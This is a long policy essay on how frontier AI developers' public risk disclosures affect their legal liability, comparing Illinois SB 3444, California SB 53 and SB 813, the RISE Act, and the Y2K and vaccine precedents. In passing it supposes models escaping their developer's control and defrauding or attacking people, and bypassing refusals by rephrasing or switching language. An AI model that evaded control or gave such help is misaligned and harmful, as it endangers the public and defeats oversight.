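# Public disclosure of critical risks by frontier AI developers as a factor in legal liability

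## How disclosure can affect a developer's liability

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models publish some of what they know about the models' dangers. Public disclosure of critical risks means telling the public how a model might cause, or help to cause, mass death, mass injury or around a billion dollars in damage, and what the company has done to prevent it. Companies mostly do this through safety frameworks and transparency reports. A safety framework describes how the company tests for dangerous abilities, which results it considers alarming and how it will respond to them. A transparency report, which many developers call a system card, accompanies the release of a particular model and summarises the results of its tests.

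When a frontier AI model contributes to a disaster, victims may sue the company that developed it, and a state may try to fine the company. What the company disclosed beforehand, or failed to disclose, can affect the result of either case, but people disagree about how it should. Some would protect companies that disclose risks from certain lawsuits. Others would make failure to disclose risks an additional ground for liability, prevent disclosure from reducing what victims recover, or require disclosure by statute and fine companies that don't comply. Most of the law involved is American, and much of it varies by state because each state has its own rules on compensation for injury.

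### Which companies and which disasters

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) counts only a handful, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Legislators need a more precise definition, and they have mostly based it on computing power. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws).

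The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), better known as SB 3444, uses the same figure but also covers any model whose computing cost exceeds $100 million. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 without having passed it, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026).

Each of these texts also needs a definition of disaster. So does *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill that Tsalidis (2026) wrote for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, as a draft any state legislature could take up. The three definitions look similar at first glance.

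| Text | People | Property | Other harm | What the model must have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 (bill): "critical harm" | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | $1 billion or more | None | Caused or materially enabled the harm, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through autonomous conduct that would be a crime in a human |
| California SB 53 (law): "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion in one incident | None | Materially contributed, by expert-level help with such a weapon, by an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or by evading its developer's or user's control |
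| Tsalidis's strict liability bill: "catastrophic harm" | 100 or more dead, or 500 or more with substantial injury or illness | More than $1 billion | Significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Caused the harm, by any route |

These differences would affect which cases qualify. Sixty deaths and three hundred serious injuries would meet the numerical thresholds in SB 3444 and SB 53, which combine deaths and injuries, but would meet neither of Tsalidis's. However, Tsalidis adds up deaths over twelve months across all of one developer's models, so a hundred unconnected deaths in a year would count, whereas SB 53's threshold applies to a single incident. SB 53 also defines a risk, while SB 3444 and Tsalidis define a harm, because SB 53's duties apply before anyone gets hurt. The threshold in European law is much lower, since the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", quoted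 in the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, includes a single death.

### The kinds of liability

Tort law allows an injured person to sue whoever caused the injury. Its most general claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan regards negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

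van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give an example. A company releases a powerful AI system without carefully checking how criminals might misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months somebody uses the system to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. A victim who sued would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage, each as more likely than not; Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, goes through what they involve.

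In a negligence case, duty means that the company owed care to people in the victim's position. Courts today usually accept this, though Choi thinks some might hesitate when the victims are very distant and the service is free. Breach means that the company did less than a reasonable developer would have done, and following industry custom is not a complete defense if the whole industry is careless. Causation means that the harm would not have happened but for the company's carelessness, and that it was foreseeable enough to make blaming the company fair. Damage means an actual injury, typically to a body or to property. A company that hides a grave danger is therefore not liable for negligence if no one is harmed, just as a driver in Choi's example who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but cannot lose a negligence suit.

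Under strict liability, someone who causes harm is liable even if they took care to prevent it. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the standard examples of dynamite and a neighbour's pet tiger. If the tiger bites someone, its owner pays even if the cage was good. In the case of the worm, the developer would pay however thorough its testing had been. Courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, and van der Merwe and colleagues describe them as quite hesitant to add to it. Tsalidis's bill would do so by statute, declaring the development, training and release of a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity.

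Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay when a defective product hurts someone. The defect may be in how the maker built one item, in the design of the whole line, or in the lack of an adequate warning. A plaintiff might argue that a model is defectively designed if it refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent but explains it when the user rephrases the request. People often call product liability strict, but van der Merwe and colleagues consider it a mixture of strict rules and rules that work much like negligence.

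Whether a model is a "product" is an open question. Ramakrishnan finds no state court that has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. The best-known early case left the question unresolved. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot, died by suicide. Her claims included negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). A federal judge let the suit go forward in 2025, and by January 2026 the companies had agreed to settle. A second model bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would declare frontier models products and their developers manufacturers.

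In any of these claims, the ordinary award is compensatory damages, which cover the victim's loss. Courts can add punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter others, but generally only for conduct worse than carelessness. A developer would therefore be most exposed to punitive damages if it released a model after its own staff had told it that the model could help design a pathogen.

### Five ways disclosure can matter

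A developer's liability depends largely on what it knew. People injured by a product have always known less about it than its maker, but the gap is wider with AI than with most products. In a 1944 case against a Coca-Cola bottler, which Ramakrishnan cites, a California judge observed that a victim can hardly be familiar with the manufacturing process. Outsiders can at least study the record of accidents that bottles and cars soon leave. No such record exists for an AI-assisted pandemic, and much of the evidence about how likely one is comes from tests that developers run themselves or allow others to run.

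Tsalidis writes in the findings of the product liability bill that developers have "functionally exclusive access" to evaluation results, training data and design choices. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes their practices as often highly opaque. Ramakrishnan says that society relies heavily on these companies to discover the risks, and that this is largely unavoidable. Choi allows, however, that developers may not know how to prevent some harms at a sensible cost.

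Disclosure can affect liability in five separate ways, and one document can matter in several of them at once.

A developer that does not disclose a risk can breach a duty to warn. Under Tsalidis's Illinois product liability bill, a model may be defective if the developer knew or should have known of a risk and failed to give warnings good enough for distributors, deployers (businesses that use the model or offer it to others) and end users to avoid the harm. Because the bill covers risks the developer should have known about, a company cannot excuse itself by saying it never tested for them. Another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), also treats inadequate instructions or warnings as a ground for suing an AI developer.

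The plaintiff must still prove causation by showing that a proper warning would have led somebody to act differently, which may be the hard step for catastrophic harms. For example, a medical software firm that learns its model invents drug doses can stop using it for prescriptions. But a bystander who catches an engineered virus could not have acted on a warning, and would have to identify someone else who could have.

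A published report can prove what the developer knew. When a third party misuses a product, courts tend not to hold the manufacturer liable if it could not have foreseen the misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect AI companies to have a harder time arguing that misuse was unforeseeable, partly because many of them openly acknowledge that serious misuse is possible. A report can also help the developer by providing evidence that it looked for dangers and took precautions.

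A developer's knowledge matters less under strict liability, where the claimant need not prove fault, but it can still be relevant. Tsalidis's strict liability bill has a special rule for developers that release a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let others run it. These developers are liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm in the five years after release, and a published test result could help show what was foreseeable.

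Publication can also be a condition of a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from liability if it meets stated terms. SB 3444 would create one for developers that publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, provided they did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. By default, there is no such shield. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a company can offer its compliance with every applicable regulation as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may still find against it. A safe harbour can also depend on conditions other than publication. California's SB 813, a proposal that AI Frontiers discusses, would have shielded developers that complied with a third party's standards.

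Disclosure can also affect how much a developer pays. Concealing a risk may persuade a jury to award punitive damages on top of compensation. Disclosure is less certain to help, because it also shows that the company knew of the danger when it released the model. Where several companies are at fault, Tsalidis's product liability bill would have the court consider each company's access to information about the model's risks when it divides damages among them. SB 53's civil penalty, which goes to the state, depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation.

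A false statement can also be unlawful in itself. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Unlike a tort claim, a violation doesn't require an injury. But only the attorney general can enforce the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A private plaintiff who thinks a company lied has to use older law, such as fraud or the deceptive trade practices claim in Garcia's suit.

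Suppose a system card reports that a model gave testers partial help with a dangerous virus and that filters now block such requests. After an attack, victims would cite the test result to show that the company foresaw the danger, and the company would cite the filters to show that it took care. If the filters had never worked and the company knew it, the claim that they block such requests could also be an unlawful false statement.

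### Who receives the disclosure

"Disclosure" can mean informing any of four audiences, and informing one may leave the others uninformed. Publishing information on a website reaches the public, including researchers and journalists who can check it, but the published version is usually summarized and redacted. Both SB 53 and SB 3444 let a developer withhold trade secrets and details whose release would weaken security.

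Governments can receive more information than the public does. A second Illinois measure, SB 315, did become law in 2026. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours. The public may not see such reports. California exempts its incident reports from the state's public records law, so a developer could report an incident fully to the state without its customers or neighbours learning of it.

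Customers need information specific enough to act on. Many are businesses that build a frontier model into their own software and have little ability to test it. Tsalidis's product liability bill would therefore have courts consider whether the developer documented known limitations and remaining risks "in a form usable by downstream distributors and deployers". A general statement about biological risk on a developer's website could satisfy a publication rule without helping these businesses decide what to disable.

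People harmed by a model are the last to get information, mostly through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. By then the information can only help them prove a case. Tsalidis's bill would require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years after release. If records were missing, a court could draw an adverse inference, which means holding their absence against the developer.

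Ramakrishnan expects that in egregious cases plaintiffs will usually find enough evidence to reach a jury, but that the cost and uncertainty of getting it will lower their settlements and stop some people from suing. He proposes that when a model has plainly malfunctioned, courts let the jury infer carelessness from the malfunction alone, so that plaintiffs depend less on the company's files.

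## The case for protecting developers who disclose

A published report can help plaintiffs prove what a company knew, so the company's lawyers have a reason to recommend keeping it vague. If publishing instead reduced the company's exposure to lawsuits, the company would be freer to tell the public things that nobody else can find out.

The argument is strongest for catastrophes, because discovery in a lawsuit comes only after people have died or lost their property. If the company publishes its test results when it releases the model, a virologist can point out that the test was too easy, and a government can prepare for the danger. Protecting companies that disclose would take away some victims' right to sue. A supporter can admit this and still think there would be fewer victims overall, though it is uncertain whether companies disclose more when the law protects them.

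Protection could also clarify companies' legal duties. Negligence law requires reasonable care, but nobody has settled what that means for training a frontier model. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Ball (2025) expects that, if nothing changes, judges and juries with no expertise in AI will set the first standards as accidents occur. They may set few, because most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement and leave no precedent. Juries have also awarded very different sums for similar injuries. Ball worries that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months while they compete with China. If a statute instead lists what a company must publish, the company can comply before release.

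Ball's main concern is liability for what customers do with a model. If a criminal uses the telephone to defraud thousands of people, the victims cannot sue the phone company. An electricity company may have to pay when its badly maintained line starts a fire, but not when a customer misuses the electricity. Ball expects AI to underlie most other activity in the same way, and he thinks the usual requirement that harm be reasonably foreseeable will do little to limit AI developers' liability. People use intelligence for everything they do, so almost any misuse of a machine that supplies it is foreseeable. He also notes that plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up sold mainly to Westerners, ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic and drew criticism for its weak safeguards. If it had injured someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest company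 to sue, even if it had done little to cause the harm.

I think most tort lawyers would reply that the comparison with phones and electricity is not enough to support Ball's argument, because negligence law does not make a company liable for every foreseeable misuse.

A negligence rule makes the company pay only for misuse that reasonable care would have prevented. Ball acknowledges that the industries he cites are among the most heavily regulated in America, so the public still had the protection of regulation when it gave up lawsuits against them. A defender of the comparison could answer that a jury looking back at a massacre will always find some precaution the company might have taken. That is a fair worry, but it supports a clearer standard of care more than it supports having no standard.

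### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois bill SB 3444, which Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026, would give developers liability protection in exchange for disclosure. Under the bill, a developer that did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it published a safety protocol, followed it until the model's release, and published a transparency report at release.

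The protocol has to give a high-level summary of seven things:

1. how the developer tests for reasonably foreseeable critical harms;
2. the thresholds it uses to decide that a model poses a critical risk, how it judges whether a model has reached one, and what it may do in response;
3. its mitigations, and how it assesses whether they work;
4. whether and how it will use third parties to assess the risks or the mitigations;
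5. its cybersecurity practices, including how it protects the weights of unreleased models;
6. how it will monitor the models it deploys for critical harm, and how it would respond; and
7. how it decides that a model presents new risks that call for further assessment.

The transparency report is simpler. It identifies the model, summarises the test results and describes what the developer did about any risks it found.

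A company that wrote about all seven subjects in detail would tell the public a good deal, but the bill sets no minimum for what the company must do. The fourth item covers "whether" the developer will use third parties, so a protocol stating that no outsider will check anything would satisfy it. The second item needs only an illustrative summary of actions the company might take. The permitted redactions include "proprietary information", and the developer does not have to explain what it removed. The developer also appears to have to follow the protocol only until release, so a company that promised to monitor its model for bioweapons requests, and switched the monitoring off a month after launch, could argue that it had met the condition.

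A developer would not have to publish new documents for a model if it does not reasonably foresee any material difference, in capabilities or in risks of critical harm, between that model and one it has already evaluated in a similar manner. Companies update their models constantly, and writing a new report for every small change would waste effort. However, the developer makes the comparison itself, and the clause does not explicitly require it to have published the results of the earlier evaluation. A series of small updates could also add up to a large change even if no single update was material.

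A developer with a similar protocol can also qualify in other ways. It can agree to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice for general-purpose AI. Or it can sign an agreement to give a federal agency access to its models, help the agency evaluate them for dangers such as cyber and biological risks, and let the government release information about evaluations of public models. The federal agreement could produce better information than the developer's own report because people outside the company would do the testing, but the government could choose not to release any of it.

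A developer that signs such an agreement must certify to the Illinois attorney general that it has done so, and a materially false or misleading certification would violate the Act. The bill sets no penalty for this, and it does not similarly prohibit false statements in the protocol or the transparency report. A developer whose report was false might fail to satisfy the publication requirements and so lose its protection, but the victims would first have to discover that the report was false.

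Compliance with another state's substantially similar framework would also be enough, which undermines the main argument for the bill. California's SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, so Illinois would have been giving up its residents' legal claims in exchange for documents that the largest companies already had to produce.

### What happens to a careless developer

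The bill would protect negligent developers but not reckless ones. Recklessness generally means going ahead despite knowing about a serious risk, while a negligent person may not have noticed the risk.

Suppose a company's protocol describes a test in which staff ask a model for help growing a dangerous virus. The staff ask only in English, although any competent tester would have tried other languages. The model refuses every time, and the company publishes an accurate summary of the test and releases the model. Attackers then get the instructions by asking in another language, and 150 people die.

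In an ordinary negligence case, the families could argue to a jury that the test was careless. Under SB 3444 their case would fail. The company did not intend the deaths, and it was not reckless, because nobody there had noticed the gap. It also published its protocol, followed it and reported the results. The company would have been more exposed to liability if a tester had noticed the gap and a manager had ignored the warning. The bill rewards companies for publishing what they know, but it also gives them a reason not to learn too much.

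The protection also applies only when the harm is very large. If the same attack had killed 90 people, seriously injured nobody else and done less than $1 billion of property damage, it would not have counted as a critical harm, and the company could have been liable for all 90 deaths. Ten more deaths would have made it a critical harm, and the company would have owed nothing.

In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball writes that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent the most extreme harms, because the costs would be so great that managers tend to put them out of mind. If he is right, removing liability for those harms would sacrifice little deterrence, which is a possible defence of doing so. But the public would then have to rely mainly on the published documents for protection, and the bill requires very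 little of those documents.

The concern about misuse also doesn't explain everything the bill protects. A critical harm can come from a model that does, without meaningful human intervention, what would be a crime if a person did it, and in that case there may be no misuse by a customer. Ball says few people would dispute that OpenAI should face liability if one of its models escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers. The bill would not cover a billion-dollar cyberattack that human hackers directed with a model's help, because people would be in charge of it, even though that attack is much closer to Ball's example of the criminal with a telephone.

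### Who wanted the Illinois bill

OpenAI supported the Illinois bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team testified in favour and warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site. She said state laws can be effective if they help lead towards a common federal system. A company spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).

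Companies reasonably object to following fifty different sets of rules, but Congress could set a uniform rule without granting immunity. For example, it could require the same safety report from every developer in the country and leave victims free to sue.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Its representative Cesar Fernandez told Fortune (2026) that good transparency legislation should provide accountability, and he called this bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The word "all" is a slight overstatement, because reckless developers would still have been liable. The law professor Gabriel Weil objected that the threat of liability gives companies a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, cited a poll in which 90 percent of Illinois respondents opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll probably overstates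 opposition to this kind of bargain, because it came from the bill's opponents and the question did not mention what companies would do to earn the exemption.

PPC Land reports that even the bill's sponsor, Cunningham, wrote in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, and that Illinois would continue to hold corporations responsible for negligence. That is hard to reconcile with the text he had filed. The Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee in May, the last action on the Illinois General Assembly's record.

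Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's other frontier AI bill, SB 315, on 6 July (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). It requires developers to undergo an independent audit of their safety practices every year (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026), whereas SB 3444 required no audit.

### The RISE Act and the learned intermediary

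In most American states, a drug company can usually meet its duty to warn about a prescription medicine's side effects by giving adequate information to the doctor instead of to each patient. Lawyers call this the learned intermediary rule. The rule makes sense because the doctor knows the patient, decides whether to prescribe the drug, and can understand a technical warning and act on it. Some courts have refused to apply it to mass vaccination, where patients received a vaccine without a doctor considering their individual case.

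The rule changes who must receive the warning, but the warning must still be adequate. If the company hides a side effect from doctors, an injured patient can still sue the company. The rule is also no defence to a claim that the company contaminated the drug.

U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or the RISE Act, applies similar reasoning to AI. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the bill (S. 2081) in June 2025. It would protect a developer from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses the product to serve a client. Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) gives her reasons. Professionals would remain responsible for their advice, and developers would have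 to publish enough information for them to choose their tools sensibly.

To earn the immunity, a developer would have to publish two documents before deployment and keep them up to date. The model card describes the product's training data sources, test methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards, at least as rigorously as the rest of the industry does. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including the system prompt (text that the model receives but users normally do not see), any guiding document used in training, and the instructions given to people who rate the model's answers. The developer would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and the work it is suited to.

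The RISE Act requires much more openness than SB 3444. A developer may redact from the specification only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. The information also goes to a professional who has a duty to use it.

A developer can lose the immunity if it fails to update the documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a serious new way the product fails. But an injured person would have to show that the missed update caused a harm that occurred after the deadline. If a developer discovers that its model misreads a common scan, and a patient dies because of such a misreading 20 days later, the developer may still be immune. The immunity never covers recklessness or wilful misconduct, and the bill would not override state claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation or harm outside professional use.

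The immunity would go well beyond the learned intermediary rule. It would cover errors that no warning would have prevented, and one of the bill's definitions of an error is a false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. The immunity would also apply to claims by people who were not the professional's clients. If a dam collapsed because an engineer relied on a model's faulty calculations, the people downstream could not sue a developer that had been merely careless, even though they had never hired the engineer or seen the model card. They could sue the engineer, whose insurance might cover only a small fraction of the damage.

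A dam failure is one of the few catastrophes the RISE Act would cover, because the bill protects developers only when a licensed professional uses the model to serve a client. If someone used a model to build a weapon, the developer would have no protection from lawsuits by the victims of the attack. The intermediary argument is weak in that case anyway, because an honest warning about what a model can do may encourage an attacker to use it.

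### Ball's certified developers and California's SB 813

Ball would make AI developers earn legal protection by meeting a standard that an outside body checks. A government commission would license private organisations to set safety and security standards. Developers could choose to join one of these organisations, which would audit them every year. In return, certified developers would be immune from tort suits over harm from other people's misuse of their models.

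The protection would not apply to a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent (extremely careless). Developers would also remain liable for breaches of consumer protection and civil rights statutes, and for harm from their own use of a model, such as an attack on someone by an internal system that escaped.

Developers might try to join whichever organisation was easiest to please. Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent organisation's licence, which would end the protection of every company it had certified. A careful developer would then have reason to avoid a lax organisation, since a disaster caused by another member could expose it to lawsuits. Ball calls this a blunt instrument. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a licence if half the industry had joined the same organisation.

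Ball allows that legislators could limit the protection to smaller harms, for example property damage below $500 million. Above the limit, the protection might disappear, or a court might presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let the victims prove otherwise. SB 3444, by contrast, protected developers only from liability for the largest harms. Ball's limit seems better for encouraging caution, since a certified developer would still have a great deal to lose from a catastrophe.

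His plan, however, depends on certification, not public disclosure. He includes informing the public about a model's risks among the practices that AI governance should encourage, but a private organisation could certify a developer that told its auditors everything and the public almost nothing. The public would know that the auditors had judged the developer careful, but might not be able to examine their reasons.

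California considered a similar scheme in SB 813. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the first version would have had private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models an affirmative defence. Such a defence can succeed even when the plaintiff has proved everything the claim normally requires. By May 2025 the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813* (2025). The court would assume that a certified developer had been careful unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. This was a much smaller benefit, because a plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove carelessness anyway, though it might have helped developers get rid of weak cases or persuade a jury.

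Legislators had also removed the presumption by the time Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), creates a state designation for expert AI auditors but does not require developers to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

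*California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (Mondaq, 2026), an article by lawyers, says the exact meaning of that phrase is unclear but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. This is close to the ordinary rule that a company may offer its compliance with regulations as evidence of care. The provision could even help a plaintiff if the audit found a problem that the developer then ignored.

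Removing the shield also removed the main reason Ball had given developers to volunteer. They might still want an audit to impress customers, insurers or a jury, and the state may yet ask more of them. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to recommend, by 16 November 2026, whether independent auditors should verify frontier developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. Such verification would make public reports more trustworthy, but it would not protect developers from lawsuits.

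### The Year 2000 precedent

Congress has traded legal protection for information before. In the late 1990s, many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might have failed when 1999 became 2000. Customers wanted to know whether their systems would work. Suppliers were reluctant to tell them, because an admission could help a customer sue and a reassurance could turn out to be wrong.

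The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of 1998 reduced both dangers. If a company labelled a written statement as a year 2000 readiness disclosure, a plaintiff generally could not use it against the company to prove that its contents were true, with exceptions for bad faith or fraud, among others. A company that made a false statement about the year 2000 problem was liable only if the plaintiff showed, by clear and convincing evidence, that the company knew it was false, meant to deceive or was reckless about its accuracy. The Act also temporarily exempted companies from antitrust law so that they could share solutions.

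But the 1998 Act did not protect suppliers from suits over software failures. A customer whose payroll system broke down could still sue, using other evidence to prove the defect. Congress limited such suits separately in the Y2K Act of 1999, which gave defendants time to fix problems before a suit could go ahead and restricted some damages. The Y2K Act did not cover claims for personal injury or wrongful death, which SB 3444 would have barred.

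A similar law for AI would protect the report without barring the victims' claim. Victims of an attack with an engineered virus could not use the developer's system card to prove that the model had helped testers with such a virus. They could still demand the underlying test records, question the testers and put the case to a jury. They might even be able to use the card to show what the company knew, since the 1998 law only barred using a statement to prove that it was true. Developers would probably want stronger protection, because plaintiffs would be trying to prove what they knew.

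None of the AI measures described here takes this approach, which is a pity, because it addresses the problem of self-incriminating reports with fairly little harm to victims. The precedent is limited, though, because the year 2000 problem was a known defect with a fixed date, and customers who learned about it could replace their software in time. The dangers of frontier models keep changing, and most of the people at risk are not customers.

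### The vaccine precedent

Vaccine law offers the closest precedent for protecting a company from injury claims. Ball recounts that by the 1980s, vaccine makers were among the many businesses struggling to buy affordable liability insurance. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 protected them from liability for unavoidable side effects, provided they had prepared the vaccine properly and supplied proper directions and warnings. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Act bars suits claiming that a vaccine's design was defective.

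Under the Act, a manufacturer that complied with federal drug regulation is presumed to have given proper warnings. It loses that presumption if it committed fraud or wrongfully withheld information from the regulator, or if the plaintiff shows by clear and convincing evidence that it failed to take due care despite complying. The Act also follows the reasoning of the learned intermediary rule by not holding a manufacturer liable merely because it did not warn the patient directly.

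People injured by a covered vaccine can claim from a public fund without proving that anyone was at fault. A tax on each dose pays for the fund. They must apply to the fund before suing the manufacturer, and those who reject its decision can still bring whatever claims the Act allows. Ball cites estimates that about 85 percent of the programme's spending reaches victims, compared with roughly half of the money awarded in tort cases, where lawyers and administration take much of the rest. The fund limits some payments, including a $250,000 award for a death, so a family with a strong claim may get less than a jury would have awarded.

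SB 3444 offered developers a comparable benefit with almost none of these conditions. The Food and Drug Administration reviews a vaccine and its warnings before anyone can sell it, whereas an AI developer would have written its own protocol and judged its own tests. A vaccine maker that was careless about its warnings can still lose in court if the evidence is strong enough, but SB 3444 would have protected a careless AI developer. The bill also created no fund to compensate victims. Victims of an AI-assisted attack could have sued the attackers, who would probably be dead, in prison or unable to pay. The RISE Act has no fund either, although clients could at least seek compensation from a professional who may carry insurance.

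A fund for AI disasters would be harder to design than one for vaccine injuries, which happen often enough for officials to list them and estimate their cost. Ball writes in his newsletter essay that no good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk exist. He suggests that collective insurance like the nuclear industry's might become possible once people understand the risks better. PPC Land reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI would start by requiring AI companies to carry insurance, so that insurers have a reason to work out how large the risks are. Weil is more wary of the nuclear comparison because nuclear plants operate under strict safety regulation, based on a fairly clear understanding of how accidents happen. He thinks that if the government covered the worst AI losses without comparable regulation, it would be giving up on preventing them.

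## The case for adding liability when a developer stays silent

A legislature that doubts immunity would persuade developers to disclose risks could instead increase liability for those that stay silent. A developer that hid a danger would owe its victims more in damages, or would lose cases it might otherwise have won, while one that published what it knew would face the same liability as before.

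Suppose testers at an AI company find that a new model can talk a novice through the hardest step in making a nerve agent, and the company releases the model without disclosing the result. Nobody outside the company could have run that test before the release, so the businesses that built on the model, the police and the eventual victims all depended on the company to tell them. Supporters of extra liability think the company should be liable for its silence as well as for the release.

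Proposals to add liability for silence offer no immunity in return for disclosure, because disclosing a danger does not remove it. Victims could still sue a company over a careless test that it had described accurately, whereas Illinois SB 3444 would have prevented such lawsuits. Disclosure would protect the company only from the additional penalty for concealment.

American law already penalises some silence, through the claim that a supplier failed to warn.

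### What a failure-to-warn claim requires

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law that many courts follow, treats a product as defective if reasonable warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe. The plaintiff must show that the maker knew or should have known of the risk, that it gave no adequate warning, and that the missing warning led to the injury.

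A manufacturer cannot avoid liability for a danger by failing to look for it. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and expected them to test their products and keep up with research. California's version of strict liability depends on whether the risk was known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge generally available at the time. This test works less well for frontier AI, where a few companies keep much of the best knowledge to themselves. If one of them discovers a new danger and tells nobody, it can't plead ignorance, but its competitors may be able to.

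Plaintiffs in California usually plead the claim under both negligence and strict liability. To prove negligence, they must show that a reasonable company would have given the warning. The company may be strictly liable even if a reasonable company could have thought the risk too small to mention.

The warning must also reach somebody who can use it. A paragraph deep inside a system card is unlikely to count as a warning to a teenager who uses a chatbot, although it might be enough for a hospital's software team. The principle that disclosure earns no immunity is ordinary product law, because even an adequate warning does not excuse a bad design. Under the Restatement, a maker that can reasonably design a danger out of a product generally has to do so rather than just warn about it.

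Many of these claims fail because the plaintiff cannot prove that a better warning would have prevented the harm. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2004), a widow claimed that Pfizer should have warned doctors more strongly that its antidepressant Zoloft could lead to suicide. She lost because her husband's doctor had not read the information Pfizer did supply, so a better warning would not have changed the prescription. Some states help plaintiffs by presuming that people would have followed an adequate warning unless the defendant shows otherwise.

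A maker may also have to warn people about a danger it discovers after the sale. Not every state accepts this duty. The Restatement applies it when a reasonable seller would give the warning, which depends on four conditions:

1. the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk;
2. it can identify the people to warn, and they probably don't know about the risk;
3. it can get the warning to them, and they can act on it; and
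4. the risk is serious enough to justify the trouble.

A company that runs a model on its own servers could easily meet all four conditions. It has its customers' email addresses, and it can also change the model or switch it off, which a car maker cannot do to a car it has sold. A company that has released a model's weights may not know who holds copies. It could post a notice, but the person it most needs to reach may want to misuse the model. Under the Restatement, a seller has to recall a product only if the government requires it, though a seller that starts a recall voluntarily must carry it out with care.

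### Concealment and punitive damages

Keeping quiet about a known danger can also justify punitive damages. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a slide presentation on the recent lawsuits, lists such silence among the grounds on which plaintiffs have won punitive damages in product cases.

The standard is demanding. In California the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can include consciously disregarding other people's safety, and fraud can include deliberately concealing an important fact. The plaintiff must also connect the conduct to somebody senior. If a junior tester found the nerve agent result and nobody passed it on, punitive damages would be hard to win. The case would be easier to prove if the company's safety framework required such results to go to executives, because the company would struggle to claim that they did not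 know about the danger.

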